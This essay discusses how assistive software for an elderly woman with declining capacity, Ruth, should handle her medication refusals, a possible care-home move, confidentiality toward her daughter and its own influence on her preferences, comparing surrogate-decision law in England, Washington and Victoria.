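Ruth authorised the software to order her medicines and remind her about them, but not to make her take them. Reminding her every ten minutes would come close to making her take them. The software should ask her why she is refusing. On some mornings she says the tablets make her bruise and that she knows they prevent strokes. She may well have capacity to refuse on those days. On other mornings she says she has already taken the tablet, or that it belongs to her late husband. If she thinks she has taken it, the software can show her the tablet still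 in its compartment, and she may then change her mind.

Her record supports treatment. At 81, a month after her sister's stroke, she told Frances that she feared a stroke more than death and would put up with almost any treatment to avoid one. But she said this before she had the bruises. Her doctor should explain the options again on a good morning, perhaps with Frances there, and might offer another drug or a different time of day for taking this one. He might also decide that, because of her falls, the drug is no longer worth the risk.

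A few missed tablets may do no damage, so there is some time to talk, though a stroke may do permanent damage. The doctor should decide how many missed doses trigger a call, and Ruth should agree in advance who receives it. She chose her pharmacist first and then Judith. Meanwhile, the software should keep ordering the tablets, because she may want to take one tomorrow.

If Ruth can decide, her refusal stands under all four laws. If she cannot, Judith might have to decide differently in each place. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, an English attorney cannot make such decisions while the donor has capacity, or overrule a qualifying advance decision. Otherwise Judith must act in her mother's best interests. Judith would weigh Ruth's fear of strokes against Ruth's present refusals, the bruises and the distress of a daily argument, and might reasonably let Ruth stop.

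In Washington, Judith needs a specific grant of authority to make health care decisions, according to a state legislature bill report. *Agents—Duties—Liability—Disclosures*, the state's version of section 114, then requires her to follow any of her mother's reasonable expectations that she actually knows about. What Ruth told Frances therefore doesn't bind Judith until she learns of it. Once the software shows her the record, she probably has to follow it, and she should consent to treatment.

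A Washington guardian would not change that result, because under the Washington State Legislature's *Powers of guardian for adult* he must defer to the health care agent Ruth appointed. If she had no agent, he would apply the general standard for guardians and take account of her present and earlier wishes.

In Victoria, a separate 2016 Act covers medical treatment. The Office of the Public Advocate's *Guardianship Guide* (2020) explains that the decision-maker must make the decision the person would have made. They first consider any values directive, a formal statement of the person's values and treatment preferences, then other preferences and the circumstances in which the person expressed them, and then the person's values more generally. Ruth's refusal would therefore matter little if she made it thinking the tablet was her husband's. The guide describes no exception for serious harm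 here, so Judith might have to accept a dangerous refusal of treatment if Ruth would have chosen it, although a guardian could override Ruth's wish about where to live.

Judith's consent would not make Ruth take the tablet. If Ruth keeps refusing, someone has to decide whether the drug's protection is worth the struggle of giving it to her. The software should not order a form of the drug that a carer could hide in her food.

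### The care home she had ruled out

Ruth is 86. She has twice left the gas on, and a driver once found her in the road at four in the morning. Carers visit twice a day. An overnight carer would make her much safer, but her savings would pay for only a few months.

At 81, she told Frances that she would never live in a care home. Her mother had died in one, and she hated the smell and the locked doors. But when she stayed in a home for two weeks while Judith was abroad, she sang every afternoon and told her daughter it was a nice hotel. Now that she is back in her own house, she says she is staying there.

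The software has no authority to choose where Ruth lives. It can tell Judith how often the front door opened at night, if Ruth agreed to the sensor, but it should not book a removal van or cancel the groceries before a human has decided. It can also help Ruth take part in the decision. A photograph of her singing at the home may remind her which place they are discussing, though a visit with Frances would be better. The decision is Ruth's if she understands that moving means leaving her house and can weigh that against the danger at night.

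If she can't, her reasons for ruling out care homes matter as much as the word "never". She may not have meant to rule out a home with a garden and unlocked doors. A month's trial would be fairly easy to reverse as long as she keeps her house, and the software could go on paying the household bills. Selling the house would make going back almost impossible.

| | How the surrogate decides | If Ruth refuses to move or wants to leave |
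|---|---|---|
| English attorney for welfare | By her best interests, considering past and present wishes together | If the home deprives her of her liberty without valid consent, she is entitled to safeguards and a route to court |
| Washington guardian | By what she would choose, unless it would unreasonably harm or endanger her | No care home may detain her on the guardian's consent |
| Agent under section 114 | By her known reasonable expectations, for decisions the document covers | Section 114 itself sets no procedure |
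| Victorian guardian | By her will and preferences, unless overriding them is necessary to prevent serious harm | As a last resort, the tribunal can authorise someone to make her comply |

In England, Judith could give real weight to the two happy weeks and choose the home. Under section 114, what Ruth said at 81 matters more, if Judith knows about it. If the power of attorney covers only money, Judith cannot use it to decide where her mother lives, but she might still refuse to sell the house because she knows Ruth expected to die there. She would then have to ask whether Ruth could reasonably expect that once the money for carers had run out.

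A Washington guardian would have to decide whether Ruth's old refusal or her recent enjoyment better shows what she would choose. Disability Rights Washington, an advocacy group, describes a case in which the state's Supreme Court upheld a guardian's good-faith finding that a person would not have wanted to live in a nursing home. The group adds that the state's standards of practice allow a professional guardian to remove someone from her home only to prevent significant harm or because of financial constraints. Ruth's guardian could cite both reasons for moving her.

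A guardian in Victoria, Australia, would consider how serious and how likely the harm is, and being in the road at night probably meets the test. The Office of the Public Advocate suggests thinking of a person's will as what gives her life meaning, and her preferences as what she likes. On that view, Ruth's refusal to live in an institution may be part of her will, and the singing may be a preference. The office tells guardians in its guide to try to reconcile such evidence, but it doesn't rank will above preferences or preferences above will. A small home with a piano and an open garden might satisfy both.

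The largest practical difference arises if Ruth tries to leave the home. In Victoria, the tribunal could make an order letting her guardian enforce the move, but it would have to reassess the order within 42 days. In Washington, the home would have to let her go unless the laws on involuntary treatment applied.

### What her daughter may know

Judith would have liked to hear about Martin when the gifts began. But Ruth was then capable of deciding about them, and she had chosen Frances for questions about money so that Judith would not find out. If the software had told Judith, it would have broken a promise in order to prevent a harm that Ruth was entitled to risk.

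Someone can agree to share a fact without agreeing to share what the software infers from it. Ruth might let Judith see that the electricity bill is paid, for example, without agreeing that the software may tell Judith that Ruth is probably developing dementia. If the company in the example above messaged a relative after every alarm, 90 of the 170 families would receive false news. A later correction might not help much, because Judith may still take every forgotten birthday as a symptom.

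The software should first ask Ruth whether she wants to tell anyone. If she cannot answer and the matter cannot wait, it should contact the person she chose for that subject and tell that person only what they need to know. Ruth could also agree at 81 to some exceptions, such as calling Judith if she is outside at night. Without such an agreement, the software should contact Judith against Ruth's wishes only if Ruth faces serious harm and probably cannot protect herself.

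Judith needs more information once she is acting for her mother, but not all of it. To decide about the gifts, she has to know the amounts and what Ruth said about them, but she doesn't need to read her mother's messages to Martin. Victorian law similarly limits guardians, who may not disclose confidential information they gain in the role unless the order or the law authorises it. In England, a surrogate must consult people interested in the person's welfare where practicable and appropriate, but doesn't have to show them everything.

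This will sometimes fail. Frances might die, or side with Martin. Chang and colleagues cite research on how hard it is for software in a family to decide when to keep secrets and whether to take sides. Ruth should name a second person, and the software should ask her to review both names every year while she can.

### Preferences the software helped to form

By the time Ruth is 86, much of the evidence about what she likes comes from software that has been influencing what she does. Suppose it reminds her about choir every week for 50 weeks, and she goes 30 times. Because she ignored 20 reminders, it then reminds her only once a month. The next year it sends 12 reminders and she goes 7 times.

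Ruth went singing 30 times in the first year and 7 times in the second, and Judith might conclude that Ruth has lost interest and choose a care home without music. But Ruth went after 60 per cent of the reminders in the first year and 58 per cent in the second. The main change was that the software sent her far fewer reminders. Anyone who wants to learn her preferences from the log must be able to see what the software offered her as well as what she chose.

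The same thing can happen with people. If the software puts Martin's calls at the top of the screen because she answers them most often, she will probably answer them even more often. After two years he may be her closest friend, partly because the software made everyone else harder to find. The friendship is still hers, and it would be cruel to treat it as fake. But it is weaker evidence that she would have given him her savings than a friendship she had kept up without the software's influence.

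The software's influence is most worrying when a decision depends on what Ruth seems to want now. Under the 2026 ruling from Northern Ireland, a person's acceptance of where she lives can count as valid consent to confinement. If the software showed Ruth cheerful pictures of the care home for a month, it could help create the acceptance that removes her safeguards. When it helps her decide, it should show her the disadvantages as well, and someone should ask her what she wants without the software present.

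Any calendar will have some influence on what Ruth does with her day, as a human carer would, but designers can make that influence easier to see and correct. They should keep the record she made at 81 unaltered and add new, dated entries beside it. The software should also occasionally offer activities it has stopped suggesting. If Ruth still turns down choir after several fair invitations, that is better evidence that she no longer wants to go.

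### When evidence of incapacity weakens the software's authority

The software acts on Ruth's instructions, so evidence that she can no longer give or withdraw them casts doubt on its authority to continue. Human agents have the same problem when a power of attorney is not durable. Powers of attorney are still non-durable by default in Washington, according to *Power of Attorney*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie. Ruth's agreement with a software company may not mention incapacity.

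This gives the company a reason not to check whether Ruth can manage her account. If it finds that she cannot, it may lose a customer or take on new responsibilities, but her subscription continues if it never asks. Software that stopped working at the first alarm would be worse, though. In the example above, it would stop paying the electricity bills of 90 healthy people, and the 80 impaired people would lose help just as they came to depend on it.

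Ruth can solve much of this at 81. She can use her durable power of attorney to let Judith keep using the software, and list in her instructions which tasks should continue if her own capacity is in doubt. The software could keep paying existing bills and ordering regular medicines, but hold gifts and payments to new people until Ruth can decide about them or Judith takes over those decisions. It should hand over one type of decision at a time, because treating Judith as in charge of everything once Ruth loses track of her gifts would take away choices Ruth can still make.

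The arrangement could survive the appointment of a guardian. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Special limitations on guardian's power*, a guardian cannot revoke the adult's power of attorney, and the appointed agent's authorised decisions take precedence over the guardian's unless a court orders otherwise. The software might also help Ruth avoid guardianship, since the legislature's *SSB 5604*, a guardianship bill, lists "appropriate technological assistance" among the less restrictive alternatives.

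A judge considering such an alternative would probably want to see the log. It would show the untouched tablets, the gas and the night in the road, and a lawyer arguing for a guardian could make a strong case from those entries alone. The software should therefore also record the decisions Ruth made well with help, such as the mornings when she understood what she had given Martin and decided to send him less.
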